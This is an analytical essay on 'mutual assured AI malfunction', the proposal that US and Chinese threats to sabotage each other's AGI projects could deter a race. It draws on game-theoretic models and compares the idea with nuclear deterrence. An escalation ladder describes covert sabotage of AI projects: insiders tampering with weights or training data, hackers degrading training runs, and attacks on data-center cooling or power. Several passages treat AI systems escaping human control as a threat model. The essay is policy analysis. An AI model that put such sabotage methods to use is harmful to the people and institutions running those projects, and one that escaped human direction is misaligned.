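# Mutual sabotage as a stabilizer between the United States and China when both believe the first to AGI wins

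## The proposal and the problem it addresses

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a condition in which each state expects its rivals to disable any AI project that threatens to give it dominance over them. The term comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States, China and other powers could deter one another in this way, somewhat as nuclear-armed states do. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Their strategy combines deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive.

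The proposal is about superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive work. Discussions of a US–China race are usually about an earlier milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all cognitive work. The two are connected because AGI could do AI research, and so might lead quickly to superintelligence.

### Why a government would break an agreement

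Suppose the two governments agreed to go slowly. Either of them might privately hold what can be called winner-take-all belief: that the first state to reach AGI gains a lasting and overwhelming advantage. That government then has a reason to break the agreement in secret, and a further reason in its suspicion that the other side is thinking the same thing. An essay in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, spells out where the belief leads. The losing nation "will be dominated at best" and at worst faces destruction in a one-sided war, so the United States must win. (The essay then rejects this. Its view is that the closer the race, the more sense a truce makes, since a truce could bring both countries to transformative AI at about the same time and so preserve the balance of power.)

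Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduced the temptation to one inequality. In their model, written for the RAND Corporation, two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that skimps on safety. Exactly one of them gets AGI first. It receives a payoff *A*, and the other country receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*, somewhere below one half. And if anyone accelerates, both countries pay a cost *c*, which stands for shared catastrophes such as an AI system that nobody can control. A country whose rival keeps to the baseline gains by accelerating whenever

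$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$.

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better winning is than losing. With the invented figures *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, it equals 16. If *c* is 10, two patient countries expect 60 each, a lone cheat expects 66, and two cheats expect 50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had waited. If *c* is 20, a lone cheat expects only 56, so patience becomes stable, but only while each country trusts the other to be patient too.

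In this model, a winner-take-all belief means a very large gap between *A* and *B*. Only a very large *c* can outweigh that gap, and both governments have to believe *c* is that large. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires both countries to agree that the risks exceed the prize and to have some way to verify what the other is doing. Their model doesn't include sabotage, so a country can respond to a rival's acceleration only by accelerating too. MAIM is meant to add sabotage as another response.

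The existing arrangements between the two countries do not slow AI development in either one. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), which also notes that Trump has described beating China as the main thing that matters in AI. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Two months later the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

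### How a rival's project threatens a state

The winner-take-all belief rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival, even one with nuclear weapons, can resist. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "strategic monopoly". The route they worry about most is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. In an interview that Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025) published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks roughly estimated that a company with some 200 human researchers could gain 100,000 world-class artificial ones, each working at a hundred times human speed. A lead of a few months might then grow too large for anyone to close.

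Nuclear weapons would not protect the country left behind if AI undermined its deterrent, which depends on weapons that survive an enemy's first strike. Hendrycks's examples are AI that makes the oceans transparent, so that missile submarines can no longer hide, and a breakthrough in missile defense. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the argument does not depend on any particular weapon. The ability to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else matters more, and a promise to use that ability peacefully would not reassure the states that lack it.

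The same recursion could also end in loss of control, in which an AI system escapes effective human direction. People would supervise very little of the work while AI systems redesigned other AI systems, and the resulting system might not obey the government that paid for it. An accident in a rival's program would then endanger other countries too.

A state has cause for alarm whichever way a rival's project turns out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can undermine its rivals, or loses control and endangers everyone. The argument is clever because it gives officials who expect an obedient weapon and officials who expect an uncontrollable one the same reason to stop a foreign bid, meaning another state's attempt to reach superintelligence alone and ahead of its rivals. They do not have the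 same reason to refrain from a bid of their own, because those who expect obedience see a prize in it.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "maiming attack" for an act meant to delay or disable a rival's AI project. They arrange the options as an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses from mild to severe:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building, how far along it is and where it is weak. At most companies, Hendrycks thinks, one unpatched flaw in the staff's messaging software would be enough.
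2. Covert sabotage. Insiders, some of them under blackmail, tamper with training data, with a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or with the factories that make AI chips. Hackers quietly degrade training so that the finished model disappoints. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the victim may never be sure that anything happened.
3. Overt cyberattacks. The attacker shuts down a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant, and accepts that the victim will notice.
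4. Kinetic attacks. Missiles or other physical force destroy the data center. The three authors regard this as a last resort and probably unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or starts up the ladders that already exist for conventional and nuclear war.

Most of the proposal's appeal comes from the lower rungs of its escalation ladder. If a state can sabotage a rival's training run without killing anyone or even being identified, its threat to do so is more believable than a threat to bomb a nuclear power. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore advises states to improve their cyberattacks against AI projects, so that they are less likely to need the upper rungs.

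### Keeping the standoff steady

Such a standoff could go wrong quickly if left alone, and the MAIM chapter proposes several measures to prevent this. One is to clarify the escalation ladder. Each side's readiness to maim should be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know of it, know that the other knows, and so on. A government that finds an intruder in its cooling systems should then be able to recognize the intrusion as a warning about its AI project, and have less reason to mistake it for the start of a war.

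Another measure is to put large data centers in remote places. This follows the Cold War principle of "city avoidance", under which each side aimed its missiles at military bases and spared population centers. Hendrycks applied the principle to electricity in the Lawfare interview. Disabling the power plant beside a data center may be the least violent way to stop it, but if the plant also serves a city, the attack cuts power to people who have no connection with AI.

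The third is inspection. Most data centers run ordinary commercial services, and a state that cannot tell which ones are being used to pursue superintelligence may attack the wrong ones, or all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give each side leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, which would protect commercial and military secrets.

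The oddest measure is an understanding that states will not harden their AI projects against attack. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defenses because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike. By analogy, a state that buried its data centers or sealed its laboratories would look as if it were preparing a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues further that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

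This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the strategy. The Center for AI Safety wants developers to guard model weights like classified intelligence to keep AI from terrorists, but MAIM requires that Chinese spies can still penetrate those same developers. Hendrycks's answer in the interview was partly resigned. He said that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, make American companies uncompetitive, and make the standoff less stable anyway. Perhaps some level of security would stop a terrorist group but not a great power, though the range would be narrow.

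### The difference from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks has said he chose the acronym MAIM largely to allude to MAD, mutual assured destruction. Under MAD, two nuclear-armed states can each absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither gains by striking first. MAIM resembles MAD in that both sides are vulnerable and know it, but the mechanism is different.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the act's failure. MAD works by punishment, because the attacker's cities would be destroyed even if its first strike went exactly to plan. MAIM works mainly by denial. A state that makes a bid for superintelligence loses the project and the money and time spent on it, and it risks losing much else only at the highest level of escalation.

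The timing also differs. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas a maiming attack has to come before the rival finishes its project, since afterwards it may be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear program. "Preventive attack" is probably the better term, because it means attacking now in the expectation that a rival will be much stronger later. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself uses the phrase "preventive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja fairly conclude from the contrast with nuclear retaliation that some standard objections do not apply. MAIM does not need weapons that survive a first strike, nor does it need the victim to know who did the damage, since a government that expects its project to be sabotaged has reason to hesitate whether or not it can identify the attacker.

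A nuclear threat succeeds only if nobody carries it out, but a state can carry out a threat of sabotage and be satisfied with the result, because it wanted to delay its rival in the first place. Deterrence may then gradually become habitual mutual sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found this outcome in a simple model of the United States and China that he also published with RAND. When the two countries play once, cooperation produces the most economic growth, yet the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root found conditions for cooperation after he added cumulative dangers to the model, such as misuse and AI systems with the wrong aims. These dangers are similar to the *c* on which cooperation depended in the earlier RAND model.

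### A description and a recommendation

The case for MAIM contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The descriptive claim is that each state can already wreck the other's project and expects the other to do the same. The normative claim is that states should preserve this condition through the measures above. A government could accept the descriptive claim and respond by fortifying its data centers. Someone could also doubt that the condition exists yet and still think it worth creating.

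*Superintelligence Strategy* is inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. In the abstract, MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers; in the summary, the world is "already approaching" it; and in the answers to common questions, it "may soon exist". In the interview the same month, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that Chinese officials currently thought this way. He expected them to adopt this view as AI became more prominent. The difference matters because deterrence depends on what the other side expects. In March 2025 there was decent evidence that the superpowers could sabotage each other's projects, since data centers are large and exposed and security at most laboratories was lax. The claim that each already expected sabotage was closer to a forecast. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more cautious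 about a similar "Threat of Sabotage" regime. It says that such a regime may be the default, but reports considerable uncertainty about how likely it is, what it would look like and how stable it would be.

MAIM's proponents have also shifted somewhat on how stable the default condition is by itself. The original paper presents it as stabilizing without lengthy treaty negotiations, provided that states "collectively recognize" their situation. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja described the default as "unstructured preemption" and wrote that without cooperative measures, escalation among rational states is unavoidable. They still hold that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but say the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They hope the standoff will last for some years, until states can move to a sturdier arrangement.

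The strong version of the claim is the one worth testing, because it would remove the obstacle identified in the first RAND model, in which Abraham and colleagues need the two governments to share an estimate of the danger. If recognizing their mutual vulnerability is enough, the governments can disagree about almost everything that AI will bring. American officials might fear Chinese domination, Chinese officials might fear an American accident, and both might still believe that the first to AGI wins. Each side would hold back because it expected its own bid to fail. But it is unclear whether that recognition can replace agreement about AI, because winner-take-all belief gives a government more reason to sabotage a rival's bid and also more reason to gamble on making one.

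## What each side has to believe

Under MAIM, one state considers making a bid for superintelligence and another threatens to sabotage it. The United States and China would each be doing both at once. Four beliefs matter, and the two roles depend on different ones, so it still helps to separate a racing state from a threatening state.

| Belief | Who has to hold it | Who has to know about it |
|---|---|---|
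| The prize is decisive | The threatening state, unless it fears loss of control | The racing state, at least roughly |
| AI may escape control | The threatening state, unless it thinks the prize is decisive | The racing state, at least roughly |
| Sabotage would work | Both states | Both states, as common knowledge |
| The rival would go through with it | The racing state | Both states, as common knowledge |

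The threatening state needs a reason to strike, which can be either a belief that the first to AGI wins or a fear that AI will escape human control. The racing state can be deterred without either, but it has to expect its bid for AGI to fail, which means believing that sabotage would work and that its rival isn't bluffing.

Mutual sabotage can be a stabilizer only if beliefs about sabotage are common knowledge. Suppose Chinese hackers had secretly found a way into every large American training cluster. They could stop an American bid for AGI, but they couldn't deter one, because nobody in Washington would know about their access. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines deterrence as imposing penalties on an act to make it less attractive, and a penalty that nobody expects can't do that. Now suppose Washington did know and had decided to hold back,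 but Beijing didn't realize this. Beijing might sabotage American projects anyway, on the assumption that its threat had failed.

The threatening state's motive can be less clear. Washington would have to see that Beijing was alarmed, but it wouldn't have to know whether Beijing feared American domination or an American accident. Washington wouldn't have to share the fear either, whereas cooperation in the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Root depends on shared dangers. A government that dismisses the risk of losing control of AI will still hold back if it expects a frightened rival to sabotage its project.

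Each side must also be at least partly aware of the other's alarm. A government that secretly believes the first to AGI wins is fully tempted to race, but its secret belief gives its rival no reason to expect an attack.

### Who thinks the prize is decisive

Leave loss of control aside for a moment and consider only winner-take-all belief. Either state may hold it or not, which gives four cases.

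If both governments believe that the first to AGI wins, each has a strong reason to sabotage the other's project and a strong reason to try to get there first. Each can also infer from its own position how desperate the other would be, which makes threats of sabotage easy to believe. But when the prize looks that large, even a modest chance of evading sabotage may seem worth taking, though how modest depends on the payoffs. Stability then depends almost entirely on whether sabotage would work. A government that thinks it has found a way to hide or protect its project has every reason to try.

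If only the racing state believes that the first to AGI wins, and its rival sees no great risk of an AI accident, the threat of sabotage doesn't deter it. Suppose Washington expects superintelligence to settle the contest with China, while Beijing sees AI as a good way to run factories and has little fear of an accident. Beijing then has no reason to risk a conflict over a data center, and Washington knows it. A huge government AI project might change Beijing's mind, which gives Washington a reason to appear uninterested in AI. If Beijing did fear an accident, it might attack the project even without believing that the first to AGI wins.

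If only the threatening state believes that the first to AGI wins, deterrence ought to be easy, because the racing state would be giving up something it values only moderately. Misunderstanding is the more likely problem. A government that thinks of AI as ordinary commerce may not realize that its rival sees its AI development as a bid to win. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that people regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, but firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. The racing state might well mistake sabotage for unprovoked aggression. It might also have no government project to stop. Private companies do most of the work in the United States, and a foreign government may believe the state is behind them whether or not it is.

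If neither state believes that the first to AGI wins, neither will bid for dominance or strike to prevent a bid, so there is nothing for MAIM to deter. Companies may still build dangerous systems in the meantime, and the situation is stable only until one government changes its mind. If both eventually do, it is unlikely to be at the same time, so there will probably be a period when one of them could make a bid undeterred.

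### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has put numbers on the argument. In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumed for simplicity that the United States leads and China makes the threats, and reduced MAIM to three premises:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This means either that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power. Delaney's credence is about 70%.
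2. If so, China will carry out maiming attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. About 60%.
3. If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. About 60%.

Multiplying these credences gives about 25%. Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, though the multiplication doesn't require this because each credence is conditional on the premises before it. The first premise covers two of the four beliefs, since a Chinese official could accept it out of fear of either American domination or an American accident.

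If it were certain that China would expect disempowerment, and the other credences stayed the same, the total would rise only to 36%. On these figures, most of the doubt is about what the two governments would do rather than what China believes. That probably understates the importance of belief, because the other credences would change too. Delaney expects the strength of China's convictions to determine how far it would escalate.

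The 25% is closer to the chance of sabotage followed by an American retreat than to the chance of successful deterrence. If the Chinese threat were so convincing that the United States never made a bid, there would be no attacks and no six-month delay, so the second premise would be false even though deterrence had worked. Delaney does note that an American government expecting to lose such a confrontation might choose not to race, or at least not visibly. The estimate is also one researcher's judgment about events that have no track record.

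### Would the first state really win?

Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely, so what China believes should depend a good deal on what is true, though Delaney concedes that forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than spying on it. Could the first state to get superintelligence dominate the others?

Whether the first to AGI wins depends on the gap in capabilities. Being first by a week would mean little if the runner-up's systems were nearly as good. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the gap will become large. They note that between 2022 and 2025, AI advanced at a manageable pace and China stayed about six months behind. A follower could also catch up by stealing a trained model, which is a file of weights. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely do this if it wanted to.

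Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could open a gap that ordinary progress has not. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the consequences of doing a decade's research in a year. At that pace, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old rate. Even theft might not close such a gap. Delaney observes that China has less computing power and might fall behind even with an identical model. This seems right, at least for a recursion, because the number of artificial researchers a country can run depends on how many chips it has.

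MAIM works only if the leader would pull ahead neither too quickly nor too slowly. If it took days, China might find out too late to respond. If it took many years, others would keep up, leaving no decisive lead to prevent. Delaney thinks a pace of months to years would probably give China time to notice.

Nuclear weapons raise a different objection, because they might protect a country that had fallen far behind. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world. They aren't sure it will survive, but they give several reasons to think it might. Warheads are a 1940s technology, and the first ones contained no computers. The United States spreads its weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, and doesn't connect them to a network that an enemy could hack. AGI might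 produce much better sensors, but physics limits how much anyone can learn from the sound of a submarine's engine in churning seawater. Delaney adds that an attack on an arsenal would have to succeed almost completely. Even if swarms of tiny drones blocked most of a country's missile launchers, dozens of warheads might still be left.

A frightened state could also make its arsenal harder to neutralize. It could let more people order a launch, in case an assassin killed the president. It could build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps telling it not to. It could hide a stockpile and threaten to set off a nuclear winter. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because they would make an accidental or rogue launch more likely.

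All this is good reason to doubt that the first state to reach AGI could soon dictate terms to a nuclear power, but weaker reason to think the loser would be fine. A nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes are high enough, and Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to do very well in conflicts below that level. They suggest that if China won the race, the United States could still defend its own territory but couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. China would presumably face the same problem if the United States won. Delaney's first premise requires only that China expect to stop being a great power, and a long run of conventional defeats might be enough for that.

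Leaders may also act on the fear when it is mistaken. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but they expect the perceived danger to raise the risk of a preventive attack anyway. In one of their models, a threatened state refrains from attacking only if

$p \le c / V_B$,

where $p$ is the chance that the leading state will turn aggressive once it is dominant, $c$ is now the cost of fighting, and $V_B$ is the threatened state's loss if its rival dominates it. If fighting costs 10 and domination costs 100, the threatened state attacks when it puts the chance above 10%. If domination costs 1,000, a suspicion of just over 1% is enough.

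The model assumes American dominance, but Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. If each of these had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance of all three would be 12.5%, which is barely enough to justify an attack in the example with a loss of 100. A threatening state may therefore have to be fairly sure of several things, or think the possible loss enormous, before its threat makes sense.

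### Beliefs that make an attack more likely

RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the fullest study of how leaders' beliefs affect the danger of preventive attack. It builds a framework from earlier work on preventive war and applies it to three scenarios. The framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from a later version of the study: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive action would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes the rival making extreme demands once it is stronger.

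On this analysis, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that the first state's advantage will last. Together, these beliefs roughly amount to a winner-take-all view of AGI. If leaders instead expect AI to spread slowly through armies and economies, they will think they have time to catch up and will have less reason to use force.

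Burdette and Demelash still think war is unlikely in absolute terms. They are at the opposite end of the debate from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Patell and Guest place at the high extreme on the likelihood of preventive conflict. The RAND study's other main finding is harder to reconcile with MAIM. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of the study, states in its abstract that attacks appear relatively more likely "to preserve a monopoly on AGI" than to prevent one. MAIM relies on the lagging state to attack, or threaten to attack, before its rival succeeds, but the likelier attacker in the RAND study is a state that already has AGI and wants to stop others from getting it.

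One plausible explanation is that a state without AGI has to risk war over a forecast, while a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better means of attack. If so, believing that the first to AGI wins makes states more willing to use force, but much of that willingness appears after one of them has built AGI, when using force protects the winner.

Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, but not telling them seems crazy. Supporters of MAIM can't avoid this dilemma, because a rival that isn't alarmed won't deter anyone. Delaney therefore lists raising China's concern about a race to superintelligence among the policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. The RAND study warns that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they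 thought that a rival's AGI would leave them at the mercy of a deadly enemy and that force could prevent this without a general war. MAIM's escalation ladder, which starts with covert actions, encourages the hope that force can stay limited.

### A race that defeats itself

The belief that the first to AGI wins might also lead to restraint more directly. In *The Manhattan Trap*, published three months before the MAIM proposal, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the assumptions behind the case for an American race and ask what else follows from them. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival.

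If the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might risk war by launching a limited attack to stop it. Better security wouldn't solve this, because it would keep rivals from matching the project's progress by stealing its results, which would give them more reason to attack.

Loss of control also becomes more dangerous. A system able to overpower every other military could overpower the state that built it. It would also be harder to control, because a rapid jump in capability leaves little time to find out whether methods of control still work. A decisive lead probably requires such a jump, since other states would keep up or intervene if progress were gradual. Even a system that stayed under control could be ruinous for a democracy, because the few people in charge of it would have the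 same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma: each state likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. In one of their examples, American officials think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, so they build. If inspections lowered the 20% to 5%, they would wait.

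This is persuasive for a government that wants superintelligence only for protection, but less so for one that wants dominance and is confident it can control what it builds. Such a government may prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, which puts it back in a prisoner's dilemma. The danger to democracy also will not restrain a leader who expects to be in charge. A threat of sabotage could restrain such governments and leaders because it makes winning alone less likely, and to that extent MAIM covers a case that Katzke and Futerman's argument does not. They come close to MAIM when they suggest that, once leaders understand the danger, the specter of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

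However, they are too quick to dismiss the possibility that the United States would race against a rival sceptical of superintelligence. They write that if America's adversaries had not "woken up" to superintelligence, the United States would have no reason to race, since the case for racing assumes that the adversaries are racing too. But American officials could be wrong about what Beijing believes, or could want to finish before Beijing changed its mind.

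### What Washington and Beijing believe

Americans have been fairly open about believing that the first to AGI wins. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to acquire AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman judged that the winner-take-all view was gaining influence but that most of Washington still wanted a general technological lead. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee that AGI might bring a large first-mover advantage through a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says Republicans and Democrats generally agree that the AI race is comparable to the Cold War. By December 2025, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the idea that the first developer might gain a permanent advantage had set off a race and prompted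 calls for both a Manhattan Project and military preemption.

Participants in a RAND exercise about a Chinese or an American company reaching AGI first evidently thought it was an open question whether AGI gave a durable first-mover advantage. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential*.

Chinese beliefs are harder to read. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of an escalating race misleading. It finds no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and describes a government intent on spreading AI through the economy under a policy called AI+. The sceptic in the debate in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* translates AI+ as "AI + literally anything but AGI". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) likewise finds that Chinese developers talk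 less about AGI than American ones and compete more on efficiency and adoption, but names as exceptions Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, head of the technology company Alibaba.

But a plan can leave out something the government cares about, as China's AI+ document does with chips. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke agrees that the document never mentions AGI, and adds that it never mentions chips either.

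There is better evidence of Chinese doubts about how to reach AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found "a chorus of ranking Chinese scientists" who thought it unwise to rely on large language models alone, the approach American companies have bet on most heavily. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes Song-Chun Zhu, who considers the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". Zhu also directs a state-backed program to develop AGI, so he is unlikely to think the goal is worthless. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that China's leading state-funded institutes are exploring other routes, including "embodied" AI. The commentary in Caixin Global's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) also argues for a different route, using agents designed around values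 and cognition.

Doubt that a rival's method will work could undermine MAIM as much as doubt that superintelligence would be decisive. A Chinese official might think superintelligence would be decisive but that large language models will never lead to it. That official would not see an American data center full of them as a bid for superintelligence, and so would not sabotage it. Delaney also suggests that if such doubts persist and the American approach works, American superintelligence could take China by surprise.

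Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, argues, however, that the focus on applications is only half of China's policy. It quotes Wu calling AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Jack Shanahan and Eric Schmidt, one of MAIM's three authors, had each praised China's practical approach in recent op-eds. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University center, agreed that China was ahead in putting AI to use, but replied that it had "by no means de-emphasized" AGI.

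The wording of official documents has shifted too. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and official documents could once be read that way. But China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists the term separately from general-purpose large models, and ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* considers that reading increasingly hard to sustain. After Chinese laboratories released Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 in 2026, an article in The Wire China called it a misconception to infer from Beijing's economic focus that China is "not AGI-pilled", slang for not convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

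Most of this evidence is about what China wants to build. Much less of it is about what Chinese leaders think an American lead would do to them, which is what MAIM depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. That is plausible for people whose job is to study American power. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers connected AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, with the power of the American state. But analysts don't decide whether to attack a nuclear power, and Wildeford and Delaney think the people who do would need to be very confident about AI first.

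In 2025, then, the contest may have resembled a believer racing a sceptic, which is the case MAIM handles worst. That is probably less true by late 2026. But if Chinese leaders have become convinced while their public plans still focus on factories and adoption, they would be tempted to race, and American officials would have little reason to expect sabotage.

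## When the threat outweighs the prize

A government that believes the first to AGI wins may still hold back if it expects sabotage to stop its bid. How sure it must be that sabotage would work depends on how much it wants the prize, how much it fears its rival and how much a failed bid would hurt it. A short calculation can show how these factors combine and which matter most, although its numbers are made up because nobody knows the real ones.

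### The temptation to bid

Suppose the status quo is worth 1 to a state and a successful bid is worth $W$. If the rival wins instead, the state suffers a harm $L$. Even if the state holds back, the rival has some chance $r$ of working in secret and winning before anyone notices, so restraint is worth $1 - rL$ on average.

If the state does make a bid, sabotage stops it with probability $s$. A bid that gets through brings $W$. A bid that fails leaves the state where restraint would have left it, still exposed to the rival's hidden project, but worse off by $c$. This is the cost of being stopped, which includes wasted money, ruined hardware and any further punishment. (Abraham and colleagues used the same letter for a shared catastrophe, which is something else.) On average the bid is worth

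$(1-s)W + s(1 - rL - c)$.

Restraint pays only if this is no more than $1 - rL$. Rearranging gives

$s \ge G/(G+c)$, where $G = W - 1 + rL$.

$G$ is what a state gains if its bid succeeds. It is the sum of the prize, $W - 1$, and relief from the danger that the rival will win first, $rL$.

A government that thinks superintelligence would be valuable but not decisive might put $W$ at 2 and see no danger of a hidden rival, so that $r$ is 0. If $c$ is 0.25, then $G$ is 1, and restraint is the better choice only if sabotage would stop at least 80% of bids. A government that believes the first to AGI wins might put $W$ at 6 and $L$ at 8, and think there is an even chance that its rival will win in secret. With the same $c$, $G$ is 9 and the threshold is 97%. The first government would bid if it had better than one chance in five of evading sabotage, while the second would bid with one chance in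 36.

If failure would do more harm, and $c$ rises from 0.25 to 3, the second government's threshold falls from 97% to 75%. The threshold depends on the size of $G$ relative to $c$, so calming a government's suspicions does little to restrain it when a failed bid would do it almost no harm. If inspectors convinced the second government that its rival had no hidden project, its threshold would fall only from 97% to 95% with $c$ at 0.25, because the prize alone is still twenty times $c$. With $c$ at 3, it would fall from 75% to 63%.

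### The decision to attack

The rival has to decide whether to carry out its threat. An attack prevents the harm $L$ with probability $s$ but brings expected harm $e$ from escalation, so the rival attacks only if $sL > e$. If $L$ is 8 and $e$ is 2, it attacks when sabotage has more than a 25% chance of working.

This assumes that a bid would certainly succeed without interference, and that the winner would certainly use its power to do harm. Doubt on either point makes a state less willing to attack, as in Patell and Guest's model. They hope the United States can encourage such doubt by credibly committing not to abuse a decisive advantage.

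Reassuring China would lower the risk of war, but it would also weaken the threat that was supposed to deter Washington. If reassurance halved $L$ for China, China's threshold for attacking would double, from 25% to 50%, but its threshold for restraint would hardly move from 97%. China would be less willing to attack but almost as tempted to make a bid of its own.

How large $L$ would look in a crisis is uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They would be most likely to do so if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The paper predicts that without such evidence, policymakers would dismiss the danger as science fiction.

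### Bids that go ahead and get attacked

With the figures for strong winner-take-all belief, the two conditions produce three outcomes, depending on the chance that sabotage would work. If the chance is below 25%, neither state attempts sabotage and both race. If it is above 97%, both hold back. Between those thresholds, both states make bids and sabotage each other's. Each is acting reasonably given its own beliefs, because it thinks its bid is worth the risk of sabotage and sabotaging the other's is worth the risk of escalation.

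A stronger belief that the first to AGI wins widens this band at both ends. It raises $W$, so a state will make a bid at worse odds, and it raises $L$, so the rival will attack at worse odds too. If both governments were calmer, with $W$ at 2, $L$ at 4, no fear of hidden projects and the same costs, the band would run from 50% to 80%, less than half as wide as it is under the stronger belief.

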